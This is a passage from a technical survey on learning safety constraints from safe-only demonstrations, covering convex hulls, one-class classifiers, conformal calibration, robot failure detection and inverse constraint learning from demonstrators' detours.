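The claim is too strong if taken literally, because in any fixed dimension the hull of evenly scattered points eventually fills a convex body as points are added. But it is reasonable for any dataset that someone could collect in 100 dimensions, where halving the missing volume of a smooth body takes about 1.6 × 10^15 times as much data. Progress is this slow because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its boundary. The outer 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area, but 99.4% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume.

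The hull has no volume when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as with 50 points in 100 dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless in such cases because a new point will almost never belong to it.

Hulls can also fail below 100 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that in image classification all test samples fall outside the hull of the training set, and that the task requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space. It calls the extent of this extrapolation "significant yet limited", which suggests that the rejected images aren't arbitrarily far from the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which is about deciding where a fitted constraint can be trusted, concludes that the plain hull may be too conservative in high dimensions.

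A hull works better when the safe population is both flat and low-dimensional, even if many features are recorded. If all safe behaviour lies on one straight line in a 1,000-dimensional space, the rejection probability is still 2/(n + 1). If it lies on a circle instead, the probability rises to 1, although the behaviour still varies in only one way. A hull is therefore a reasonable tool for four carefully chosen driving features and a poor one for raw camera images.

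### When the regret disappears

A system that only needs to perform its tasks well can do so with a hull that misses most of the safe set. Suppose half of all driving tasks reward tailgating and penalise speeding, while the other half penalise both. Optimal drivers will demonstrate only (10,0) and (0,0). Their hull is a line segment that misses 100% of the triangle by volume, but the regret is zero on every task because the learner has seen both corners that are optimal for these tasks. On a new task that rewards speeding, the regret would jump to 10 because the hull doesn't include the corner at (0,10).

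Lindner and colleagues turn this into a convergence theorem. They assume that rewards are linear in the features, that every demonstrator is exactly optimal, and that future rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. Apart from ties, each demonstration is then a corner of the true safe set, and the learner loses reward only if the new task's best corner has not yet appeared. If a proportion p of tasks favours a given corner, the probability that the next task needs that corner and that all k demonstrations missed it is

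p(1 − p)^k

Adding this up over all N corners bounds the probability of any regret. To keep the total below δ, the theorem asks for

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

With δ = 0.05, this is 349 demonstrations for 4 corners and about 15,200 for 100.

Both figures are far higher than necessary. A corner that the demonstrations are likely to miss is also rarely needed, so p(1 − p)^k can never be much more than 1/(ek), where e ≈ 2.718. The sum over N corners is therefore at most about N/(ek). Under the same assumptions, 29 demonstrations are enough for 4 corners and about 740 for 100. The number of corners is still a problem in high dimensions, since a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 of them.

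Lindner and colleagues also tested the effect of dimension in a problem with a single state and no dynamics. CoCoRL's solutions were all safe. It needed more demonstrations as the number of features grew, but the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

A second theorem covers demonstrators who are only approximately optimal. It assumes that the probability of choosing a safe policy is proportional to exp(β × return), so a larger β means a more competent demonstrator. The required number of demonstrations becomes

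k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − exp(−βd/(1 − γ)))

With β = 1, five features and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the exponent is −50 and the bound exceeds 10^22 demonstrations. The bound also increases with β, so it is higher for better demonstrators, when it should be lower. This happens because the proof uses a worst-case lower bound on how often a demonstrator picks any particular policy, including the worst one. About 200 demonstrations were enough in the driving simulator, so the theorem doesn't help in deciding how much data to collect.

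The proof also has a gap. Its lemma bounds a probability density, but the proof uses that bound as if it applied to the probability that a demonstration lands exactly on a corner. If policies vary continuously, that probability is zero, and some regret will usually remain after any finite number of demonstrations. The long-run conclusion still holds, because demonstrations eventually land as close to each corner as we like, so the regret falls below any positive tolerance.

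When demonstrators are careless, regret can shrink even more slowly than missing volume. Demonstrators with β = 0 ignore the reward and pick safe policies at random. After a hundred such demonstrations in the driving triangle, the average regret on a task that rewards x is about 0.9. In a ten-dimensional version of the triangle, halving the regret takes 1,024 times as many demonstrations, because random points seldom fall near any particular corner.

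### When the smallest consistent set generalises

The hull is one case of the closure, the region shared by all candidate safe sets that fit the data. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) note in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that if a learner sees only safe examples and must never accept an unsafe point, it loses nothing by accepting the whole closure.

As the first section explained, a fixed number of examples can be enough for the closure to cover nearly all of the safe set under every distribution only if the overlaps of candidates have finite VC dimension. Boxes meet this condition because the overlap of boxes is another box, and boxes in d dimensions have VC dimension 2d. Overlaps of half-planes have infinite VC dimension because they include convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of a finite set of points on a circle. For families where overlaps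 stay in the family, *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) gives a sample size of order (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε for an error of ε with confidence 1 − δ, even when the agents being judged can improve themselves.

This theory dates from the late 1980s. In 1987, Balas Natarajan worked out the conditions under which a learner can succeed without false acceptances if its answer must belong to the assumed family. Haim Shvaytser and Jyrki Kivinen later dropped that requirement. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) call the overall picture largely negative, because almost no interesting families are learnable.

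Natarajan also conjectured that allowing a few false acceptances wouldn't make any more families learnable. Ben-David and colleagues refuted this in 2026 with an example that we restate here using a locked door. The door's rule admits badge 1 alone, badge 2 alone, or badges 1 and 2 plus exactly one other badge. The entry log contains many 1s, many 2s and no other badges. The closure is {1, 2}, which isn't a permitted rule. The learner can instead pick the third badge at random from a very long list. It will almost certainly pick the wrong one, but the chance that it picks any particular badge is tiny, so the expected error is tiny too.

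That is a success by the standards of learning theory, but the learner admits a badge that no evidence supports, only because the permitted rules don't include the cautious answer. An engineer who can use {1, 2} should do so. The example shows that requiring a rule of a particular form, such as a single linear limit, can prevent a learner from being conservative.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a family for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that a learner without randomness exists. This has no practical consequence for software, because the paper also gives conditions that settle the question whenever the possible examples can be listed one by one.

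Two recent results get around the earlier negative results by giving the learner something besides safe examples. Hanneke and colleagues let it ask whether a chosen point is safe, as Valiant's original 1984 model did, which makes half-spaces learnable without any false acceptances. In two dimensions, the method extends the two edges that meet at a corner of the hull and adds a third line to form a triangle around all the data. If the triangle's three corners are safe, the whole triangle is safe, because the safe set is convex. In the driving example, extending the edges at (0,0) and adding the line x + y = 10 gives corners at (10,0) and (0,10). Asking about those two points would raise coverage from 80% to 100%. But if the learner had used the line 5x + 3y = 40, it would have asked about (0, 13.3), which is unsafe. Asking about an unsafe point is acceptable if an expert can answer from a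 description, but not if someone has to drive that way to find out.

Lee and colleagues instead give the learner a second, unlabelled sample, drawn from a reference distribution that covers both the safe and the unsafe behaviour the system will meet. For example, the distribution could be an even mixture of real behaviour and irrelevant material. Every family with finite VC dimension then becomes learnable. In the simplest case, the number of examples needed is on the order of VC dimension/ε², where ε is the error. For half-planes and an error of 5%, that is about 1,200 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

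The guarantee is weaker than the hull's, because it limits total error but still allows some false acceptances. It also depends on the reference sample. If a kind of unsafe behaviour occurs in real use but never in the reference distribution, the assumption fails and the learner may accept that behaviour every time.

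## Can a looser region be fitted to safe data alone?

The convex hull is guaranteed to be safe if the limits are linear, but with many features it may reject nearly every new safe case. Several methods give up this guarantee to accept more cases. They fit a region around most of the safe data and let it extend slightly beyond anything a demonstrator did.

### The smallest region that holds most of the data

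A minimum-volume set is the smallest region that contains at least a chosen share α of a probability distribution. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, describe such sets as useful for detecting anomalies. Formally, the region Ω solves

minimise volume(Ω) subject to P(X ∈ Ω) ≥ α

In the driving example, suppose nine in ten safe drivers are spread evenly over the 5-by-5 square and the rest are spread evenly over the other half of the triangle. Drivers are then nine times as dense in the square as in the other half, so the square is the minimum-volume set for α = 0.9.

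If a learner knew the distribution of safe behaviour exactly, the smallest region containing 90% of it would include no unsafe area, because cutting out any such area would shrink the region without losing any safe probability. But a real learner has only a sample, and the smallest region that contains 90% of a sample is just 90% of the points, which have zero volume. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) explains that the learner therefore has to search within a limited collection of shapes. Those shapes can extend past the true limit of safe behaviour.

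*Contrastive Conformal Sets* (2026) argues that a small volume helps keep unsafe cases out when the candidate regions are nested, meaning that each region contains all the smaller ones. The smallest region that still holds enough safe examples must exclude at least as many unsafe cases as any larger one, whatever the distribution of unsafe cases. But this doesn't help in choosing which shape to start from. A disc and a triangle of equal area can let in very different policies, so the paper is right to call volume a heuristic proxy.

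### Support vectors and enclosing balls

The one-class support vector machine is probably the best-known method of this type. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region that a new example misses with at most a preset probability ν. Their method compares examples through a kernel, a measure of similarity. A common choice is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for distant ones. The kernel corresponds to a map Φ into a space with many more dimensions, where the method looks for a flat boundary between the n examples and the origin:

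minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ_i ξ_i − ρ

subject to w · Φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The learner accepts x if w · Φ(x) ≥ ρ. The slack ξ_i is how far training example i falls below the threshold ρ.

At most a fraction ν of the training examples can be outside the region. Suppose m of them are outside and we reduce ρ by a tiny amount δ. The last term then raises the objective by δ, but each of the m slacks shrinks by δ, which lowers the objective by mδ/(νn). If m were larger than νn, the objective would fall overall, so the original solution wouldn't have been optimal. With 200 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 10 can be outside.

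The bound applies only to the training examples. If γ is very large, each example is similar only to itself, and the region shrinks to small patches around the training data. These patches contain every training example but almost no new safe ones. Testing on held-back safe data would reveal this mistake, but not the opposite one, where γ is so small that the region extends past the limit.

The enclosing-ball method, which David Tax and Robert Duin called support vector data description, looks for a small ball with centre c and radius R:

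minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ_i ξ_i

subject to ‖Φ(x_i) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The same argument, with R² increasing by δ, shows that at most νn examples are outside. With the kernel above, the two methods give the same region. Without a kernel, the region is an ordinary ball. The smallest circle around the four demonstrations is centred at (4,4) with a radius of about 5.7. It accepts the unsafe policy (7,7) and rejects the safe policy (9,0). So a learner that gives up the hull's guarantee may still reject safe policies that the hull missed.

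### Distances, clusters and enlarged hulls

A simpler rule accepts anything close enough to a known safe example. Trust The Typical, a text filter by Ganguly and colleagues, works roughly this way. As the first section showed, a cut-off loose enough to accept the safe policy (10,0) also accepts unsafe policies with totals as high as 12.8.

With enough data, neighbour distances can recover the minimum-volume set. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) turns these distances into a score that estimates a p-value, roughly the share of normal cases at least as unusual as the one being tested. Keeping the cases with a p-value of at least 5% gives a region that converges to the smallest one holding 95% of the probability. This can take a great deal of data, because the number of examples needed to estimate a density grows exponentially with the number of features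 unless the learner assumes more about the density's form.

If the safe set isn't convex, a learner can divide the examples into clusters and take the convex hull of each. If there are safe paths on both sides of a pond, for example, using one hull per side leaves the pond out. The union of these hulls always lies inside a single hull of all the examples, so it is stricter, and each hull is based on fewer examples. If we cut a triangle into four equal triangles with 25 random points in each, the four hulls together miss about 29% of the area, while a single hull of all 100 points misses about 10%.

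Enlarging the hull has the opposite effect. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, let an optimiser go slightly beyond the hull of past decisions. The enlarged hull contains every point within a distance ε of the original:

CH_ε = CH + B(0, ε)

Here CH is the hull and B(0, ε) is a ball of radius ε. With ε = 0.5 in the driving example, the enlarged hull accepts (5.3, 5.3), which is unsafe because its total is 10.6. It still rejects (8,1), which is safe but lies 0.51 from the hull. Expanding the hull equally in all directions works poorly when it already touches the limit in one place and falls well short of it in another.

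Unlike Lindner and colleagues, Maragno and colleagues use the hull to keep a search near the data, where a model's predictions are more reliable. They fit a model that predicts, for example, the toxicity of a chemotherapy regimen, and then search for the best regimen whose predicted toxicity is acceptable. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* tested regions for limiting this kind of search in 37,800 experiments on seven mathematical functions with 2 to 10 inputs. When the samples were uniform, the plain hull reduced the median prediction error at the chosen solution by up to 39% compared with a box, though for one function it made no difference. The paper's own region, a hull that also includes the measured outcomes, usually did better. Enlarging that region by 5% or 10% of the width of the domain increased the error in nearly every group of experiments. A prediction error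 leads to a false acceptance only if the solution breaks a limit that the model predicts it will meet.

Sometimes no decision in the hull satisfies the learned constraint. In that case, *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) keeps the search in the hull and allows violations of the learned constraint at a penalty. This is reasonable in an iterative search that can collect new data and correct itself, but it would be a poor default for a robot that has to act on the first answer.

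### Learning constraints from feasible plans

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like deliveries and staff rotas, also have to work from acceptable examples. For example, a planner at the World Food Programme may want the cheapest food basket that people will find palatable, but nobody can write palatability as a formula. If the records contain only baskets that people accepted, the planner has safe-only data.

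Maragno and colleagues review several attempts to turn such records into constraints that a standard solver can use. For example, Kudła and Pawlak used decision trees, and Pawlak and Krawiec used genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection. Pawlak and Litwiniuk grouped the examples into clusters and wrapped an ellipsoid around each, using the directions in which the data vary most. One quadratic inequality describes an ellipsoid, whereas a hull in ten dimensions can have billions of facets.

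The smallest ellipse that contains the whole safe triangle, which has an area of 50 units, also contains 23.6 units of unsafe area beyond x + y = 10. It also includes some policies with negative times, but these are impossible and do no harm. More demonstrations wouldn't remove the unsafe area, because an ellipse can't match the triangle's shape. Fitting several smaller ellipses would reduce it, but the planner can't determine from feasible examples how many are enough. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) avoids this problem by learning from negative example solutions as well as positive ones.

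### One-class decision trees

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, wanted constraints that a person could read. Their method begins with a box around all the demonstrated states and actions. It estimates the density of the data along each feature and looks for separate peaks. It then splits the box along the feature that gives the cleanest division, and repeats the process inside each part. The estimated safe set is a union of boxes, and a list of rules such as "a speed below this value is a violation" describes everything outside it.

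A union of boxes isn't always convex, although Baert and colleagues argue that their region is convex because boxes are convex and unions preserve convexity. In their navigation example, the tree finds two rectangles that form an L around a forbidden block. The points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9) are both in the L, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.6), is not, and the learned rules correctly treat it as a violation. The method is useful here because its region isn't convex, but for the same reason the hull's guarantee doesn't apply.

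The tests used simulated robots that either drove to a goal or pushed a box there while avoiding hazards, with results averaged over 10 random seeds. On the goal task, with rules learned from demonstrations of that task, a simple robot earned a reward of 13.9 at a true safety cost of 27.9. Rules learned from the pushing task reduced the safety cost to 4.5, but also reduced the reward to 0.5. Rules learned from the goal task doubled the safety cost on the pushing task, from 26.2 to 54.5, without increasing the reward. The hazards were the same kind in both tasks, so the rules must partly describe how the demonstrators performed a task and not just what was safe.

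A second test used recordings of traffic on German motorways. Agents that followed the learned rules had fewer collisions and left the road less often than agents trained with hand-designed penalties. But some of the learned rules are odd. One treats any speed below 20.67 metres per second (about 74 kilometres per hour) as a violation, presumably because the demonstrators hardly ever drove more slowly. A car that kept to this rule in a traffic jam would crash. Baert and colleagues themselves question another rule, which pushes the car towards the left or middle lane.

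One way to loosen the region is to use a shallower tree, which has larger boxes and tended to bring more reward and more cost. Baert and colleagues also delete rules that an agent rarely breaks during training. This shortens the list, but the deleted rules could matter in a later task that rewards behaviour the first agent had no reason to try.

### Calibrating the threshold

All these methods can score how unusual a case is, for example by its distance from the nearest safe example. The learner still needs a threshold, which conformal calibration provides without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

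Suppose we want to reject at most 5% of safe cases. We fit the score on one set of safe examples, then compute it for 199 others not used in the fitting. We sort these 199 scores from smallest to largest and take the 190th as the threshold, because (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190. The system then rejects any case with a higher score.

The reason this works is a matter of counting. When a new safe case arrives, there are 200 scores in total, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 191 or higher. There are 10 such ranks, so the probability is 10/200, or 5%. (Ties can only lower it.)

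This requires the old and new safe cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint distribution. Seasonal changes in traffic could break that assumption. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate for any particular set of 199 scores typically differs from it by about 1.5 percentage points.

Calibration works for any score, so a learner can choose a region's shape by its volume and then set its size by calibration. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) notes that the connection between these two steps has received little attention.

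Nothing in the argument limits false acceptances. Suppose safe drivers are spread evenly over the triangle and the score is the larger of x and y. The threshold for a 5% false rejection rate is then about 8.4 seconds. Two cities with the same safe drivers have the same calibration scores and threshold, but they can have different false acceptance rates. The rate is 100% in a city where every unsafe driver is at (7,7), because the system accepts them all, and 0% in a city where every unsafe driver is at (12,0), because it rejects them all.

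A better score wouldn't solve this problem. If an estimated safe set contains any unsafe behaviour, some distribution of unsafe cases lies entirely inside it, and the false acceptance rate on that distribution is 100%. Only a conservative region, which contains no unsafe behaviour, has a low rate on every possible distribution, and its rate is always zero.

### Detecting robot failures from successful runs

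FAIL-Detect, the system presented in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), combines a learned score with conformal calibration. It monitors robots that have learned tasks such as folding a towel from human demonstrations, and raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. A failure here means an unfinished task, which is not necessarily dangerous. In the terms used so far, a missed failure is a false acceptance and a false alarm is a false rejection.

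FAIL-Detect computes its score from recent camera images and robot positions, and some versions also use the planned actions. The most consistent version trains a network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce noise that is too large, so the score is the squared size of the noise. Another version trains one network to copy the output of a second, randomly initialised network on successful demonstrations. The copy is usually poor on unfamiliar inputs, so the score is the mismatch between the two outputs.

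A separate 5% threshold at every moment would produce far too many false alarms over a long run. Xu and colleagues avoid this by giving each successful calibration run one number, its largest scaled deviation from the average successful run. They use these numbers to set the width of a band that changes over the task, so that a new successful run should stay within the band from start to finish with 95% probability.

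They tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot. The best score for each case had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. If the false alarm rate had been exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean missing 43% of failures. These averages are also slightly higher than a user with only successful runs could expect, because picking the best score for each case requires knowing which runs failed, and that user would have to pick one in advance.

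The learned scores generally beat a simpler method based on the distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres in the training data. The simpler method was never the most accurate in the simulated cases, but it did fairly well on the real robot.

Calibration was difficult on the real robot because successful runs were scarce. Xu and colleagues set the band width with more than 500 successful runs for one type of policy in simulation, but had only 12 to 23 on the real robot. With 12 runs, even a threshold at the highest calibration score only limits the false alarm rate to 1 in 13, or 7.7%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 runs.

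A change of conditions caused a larger problem. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual cleaning cloth with a green one. With thresholds from normal conditions, some versions of the system flagged nearly every run, including nearly all the successful ones. These successful runs no longer came from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the 5% limit didn't apply. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of them were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm, which may be true. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a user can't do that before the robot has succeeded there.

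### When the two errors have different costs

A 5% target is a convention, and a user should really choose the threshold by weighing the two kinds of error. Let π be the share of incoming cases that are unsafe, C_R the cost of a false rejection and C_A the cost of a false acceptance. If FR(t) and FA(t) are the two error rates at threshold t, the expected cost per case is

(1 − π) · C_R · FR(t) + π · C_A · FA(t)

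Held-out safe examples give a good estimate of FR(t). They give no information about FA(t), and they don't reveal π either.

Suppose one case in a thousand is unsafe, and we assign a loss of 1 to a false rejection and 1,000 to a false acceptance. Lowering the driving system's threshold from 8.4 to about 7.8 seconds would raise the false rejection rate from 5% to 10% and add about 0.05 to the expected loss. That is worthwhile if the false acceptance rate falls by more than five percentage points. The rate doesn't change if the unsafe drivers are at (7,7), which both thresholds accept, or at (12,0), which both reject. If they are at (8,8), the rate drops from 100% to zero and the expected loss falls by almost 1.

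A user can make the calculation possible by assuming a distribution for the unsafe cases. If they are spread evenly over the feature space, the rule with the lowest expected loss accepts a case wherever the density of safe behaviour exceeds a fixed level. The region this produces is a minimum-volume set. Fitting such a region therefore implicitly assumes that unsafe cases are spread evenly, which could easily be false if they come from an attacker or a common type of accident.

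Without a believable assumption, it is better to start from the false rejection rate. Lowering the threshold cannot increase false acceptances, so if those are the worse error, the user should set the false rejection rate as high as is practical. A rate of 20% may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that can pause and call for help, but even 0.1% may be too high for a car that would stop on a motorway for no reason. If even one false acceptance would be a disaster, no calibrated threshold is sufficient, and the user should keep to a conservative region or leave the decision to a person.

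To estimate the false acceptance rate, the user needs unsafe cases representative of those the system will meet, however many safe cases are available. If the system rejects every one of 300 such unsafe cases, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

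## Can the demonstrator's choices reveal what is unsafe?

A competent demonstrator's detour suggests that the shorter route is unsafe, so a learner can use the shorter routes that demonstrators avoided as unsafe examples.

Suppose a robot moves between neighbouring cells of a grid, and a demonstrator wants to reach a goal in as few moves as possible. The goal is four cells to the right of the start, and cells A, B and C lie in between. The direct route takes 4 moves, but the demonstrator goes up a row, across and back down, which takes 6. If the demonstrator is competent, the direct route must break a constraint, so at least one of the three cells is unsafe. Three cells can be labelled safe or unsafe in eight ways, and the detour rules out only the one where all three are safe, leaving seven.

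A second demonstrator, heading to a different destination, crosses A and B. Those two cells must be safe, so C is unsafe. The learner now has a correctly labelled unsafe example, even though nobody entered C.

### Generating cheaper trajectories

Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm in 2018. The learner is given the cost function, which measures whatever the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as distance, and is separate from the safety costs of a CMDP. It is also given how the robot moves, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal of each task. It looks for trajectories that meet these requirements and have a lower cost than the demonstration, and treats them as unsafe.

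On a small grid, a computer can list every trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the demonstrator's objective. A real robot has infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called hit-and-run. Each trajectory is a point in a space with one dimension for each number needed to describe it. The algorithm starts at a point in the set of better-scoring trajectories, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set.

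An integer program then looks for an unsafe set that fits both the demonstrations and the samples. Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The program requires

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells on each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells on each cheaper trajectory

In the example above, the detour gives O(A) + O(B) + O(C) ≥ 1, and the second demonstration gives O(A) + O(B) = 0, so O(C) must be 1.

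Many unsafe sets usually fit the demonstrations. To check whether a cell is unsafe in all of them, the learner marks the cell as safe and runs the program again. If no solution exists, the cell is guaranteed to be unsafe. This takes one run for each cell that no demonstration has visited.

On the 5 by 5 grid from the first section, we added as an unsafe example every trajectory that scored better than a demonstration on the demonstrator's objective. With one demonstration, this reduced the number of candidate unsafe sets from 262,144 to 11,648. With two, it reduced the number from 4,096 to 48, and with four, from 256 to 3.

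However, the generated trajectories can't prove that an unvisited cell is safe. Marking one more unvisited cell as unsafe never violates either condition, so the set of all unvisited cells is always a possible unsafe set. The four demonstrations left eight cells unvisited, so the three remaining candidates must be the full set of eight and two sets of seven, each leaving out a different doubtful cell. Six cells must therefore be unsafe, along with at least one of the two doubtful cells.

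How much the generated trajectories help depends on how the learner treats doubtful cells. A cautious learner accepts only the 17 visited cells, with or without them. A learner that accepts every cell not proven unsafe accepts all 25 from safe data alone but only 19 with the generated trajectories, and at most two of those 19 are unsafe.

### Finding the unsafe state on a bad trajectory

A trajectory that does better than the demonstrator's on the task objective may contain just one unsafe state. If 50 states are in doubt and only one is unsafe, a learner that labels them all unsafe gets 49 wrong. The integer program avoids this by requiring only that at least one of them is unsafe, but this gives the learner little information. For a trajectory through ten undecided cells, it rules out only one of the 1,024 possible labelings, the one in which every cell is safe.

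Chou and colleagues learn more from each sample by changing only a small part of a demonstration. If moving a single waypoint produces a better trajectory by the demonstrator's objective, the new waypoint must be unsafe, because every other state is on a safe demonstration. This rules out the half of the candidates that treat that state as safe.

With this approach, the learner can prove a state unsafe only if it knows that every other state on the trajectory is safe, so the state must be within one step of a safe one. If a car moves at most a metre between recorded moments, the learner can prove states unsafe only in the outermost metre of an obstacle. Proving that whole layer unsafe would be enough, because the car can't reach the interior without landing in the layer first, but the learner often can't do this. For example, when the demonstrator minimizes path length, no route shorter than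 the demonstrated one has just one state inside a long straight wall.

Recording a continuous path at intervals can also cause false labels. Suppose a more efficient path cuts through a thin wall between two recorded moments and then passes through a safe cell that no demonstrator visited. The learner infers that some part of the path is unsafe, and the unvisited cell is the only recorded one it can mark. In a test with a simulated car, Chou and colleagues found that their method had marked a cluster of cells outside the obstacle as unsafe, because the more efficient trajectories through those cells also crossed the obstacle.

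### From cells to boxes

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a formula that has a few unknown parameters, such as the edges of a box. The learner finds all parameter values that make the demonstrations safe and make the trajectories that do better on the demonstrator's objective unsafe. A state is guaranteed safe if all these values make it safe, and guaranteed unsafe if they all make it unsafe.

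When a formula describes the shape of the unsafe region, an unsafe example can prove that an unvisited state is safe. Suppose people cross a field 12 metres wide, and a single unknown stretch of it is off limits. Demonstrators have crossed at 2 metres and at 8 metres, and someone's detour shows that 5 metres is unsafe. The forbidden stretch contains 5 but not 2 or 8, so it lies between 2 and 8. Crossing at 11 metres is therefore safe, although nobody has tried it. Without the unsafe example, the forbidden stretch could have been around 11.

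But if there are two forbidden stretches, the second could be around 11 metres, which the learner would have certified as safe. Chou and colleagues show that the guarantee fails like this whenever the learner assumes too few boxes. When the number is unknown, they start with one box and add more until some arrangement fits the data. This gives the minimum number of boxes, but no amount of data can give a maximum, because the demonstrations may never have come near some part of the constraint. An engineer can keep the guarantee by allowing more boxes than could be needed, but then the learner can certify less. If the learner allowed for two forbidden stretches in the field, it could no longer certify 11 metres as safe.

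In one test, the true unsafe set was a U shape made of three boxes. After two demonstrations, two boxes were enough to fit the data, and the learner marked some safe states as unsafe. With a third demonstration, the learner needed a third box to fit the data, and the error disappeared. For a diagonal obstacle, which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly, the learner needed six boxes after four demonstrations.

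Chou and colleagues also tried the method on simulated robots. A robot arm had to keep its hand within limits on three coordinates and three angles, as it might when carrying a full cup past a person. Seven computer-generated demonstrations were enough to recover the safe region almost exactly. Five demonstrations by a person using virtual reality equipment gave a close but not perfect match. Two demonstrations were enough to recover limits on how fast a quadrotor may rotate about three axes. However, Chou and colleagues chose demonstrations that would be informative about the constraint. A version of the U-shape test with random demonstrations required more of them.

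In the arm and quadrotor tasks, the safe set was a box, so the smallest box around the demonstrations would already have been conservative. The lower-cost trajectories added evidence that the true limits weren't much further out.

### When the cost is uncertain

All of this requires knowing the demonstrator's cost function. CoCoRL doesn't, because it doesn't model why a demonstrator chose a policy, but that also means it can't learn anything from a detour. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) addresses the case in between, where the cost function is uncertain. It assumes that no small change to a demonstration would reduce its cost without breaking a constraint, though a very different route may still be better.

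The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard tool of optimisation, express this assumption in equations. For a cost c and constraints g_i ≤ 0, the main ones are

∇c + Σ_i λ_i ∇g_i = 0, with λ_i ≥ 0 and λ_i g_i = 0

Each λ_i measures how strongly constraint i keeps the demonstrator from reducing the cost further. If the demonstration doesn't touch a constraint, its λ_i is 0.

In the driving example, suppose the driver is at (8,0) and has cost −γx, so a positive γ means the driver wants to follow other cars as closely as possible. The unknown constraint is x ≤ θ. The equations give λ = γ and λ(8 − θ) = 0. If γ is known to be positive, θ must be 8. If γ might be zero, the driver may have had no reason to go further, and any limit of 8 or more fits.

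Chou and colleagues found the same effect in a test with a box-shaped obstacle. In one version, the cost function had two unknown parameters, each between −5 and 5. Negative values describe a demonstrator who wants the longest possible path and might have produced the same demonstrations without an obstacle, so the learner couldn't certify any state as safe or unsafe. Another version had 20 unknown parameters, but all were positive, so every possible demonstrator preferred shorter paths. None of them would have taken the detour without an obstacle, and the learner recovered the obstacle exactly.

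If the learner assumes only local optimality, it may be unable to certify any area as unsafe, because an obstacle as thin as a line may be enough to explain why a path has no small improvement. But this weaker assumption also avoids some false labels. If the demonstrator overlooked a shorter route on the far side of an obstacle, the 2018 method would label that route unsafe, while this one would infer nothing from it.

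The largest example was a robot bartender that had to deliver drinks without spilling them, hitting the furniture or coming too close to a customer. The program fitted 15 unknown limits from five human demonstrations in about 17 seconds. Human demonstrations aren't exactly optimal, even locally. Chou and colleagues say this makes it difficult to guarantee a conservative result, although their results were usually conservative.

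*DEMONSTRATE* estimates the cost and the constraint separately, because estimating them together is difficult and often ambiguous. For each task, the demonstrator provides some trajectories that the unsafe region doesn't affect and some that detour around it. The learner infers the cost from the unaffected trajectories, then uses it to find lower-cost alternatives to the detours. It deliberately overestimates the unsafe region, so that the estimated safe set is too small rather than too large. This works only if someone knows roughly where the danger is and can sort the demonstrations correctly. If a detour is sorted with the unaffected trajectories, the learner may infer a cost that favors detours, and the detours it examines later will then reveal less about the constraint.

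### Using distance to decide which states to blame

The integer program also becomes slow as the number of trajectories grows. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, train a neural network instead, without assuming boxes or any other shape. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier on known members of a class and on unlabelled cases, which include both members and non-members. Here the known members are the demonstrated states, which are all safe. The unlabelled cases come from a policy that tries to earn more reward than the demonstrator.

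The method repeats the following steps:

1. The learner trains the policy to earn as much reward as possible without entering states that the current classifier calls unsafe.
2. It runs the policy from the demonstrators' starting points and keeps only the trajectories that earn more than the matching demonstration by some margin.
3. It measures the average distance from each state on those trajectories to its k nearest demonstrated states, where k is usually between 1 and 3. If the distance is greater than a threshold d_r, it labels the state unsafe.
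4. It retrains the classifier on the demonstrations and on all the states it has labelled unsafe so far.

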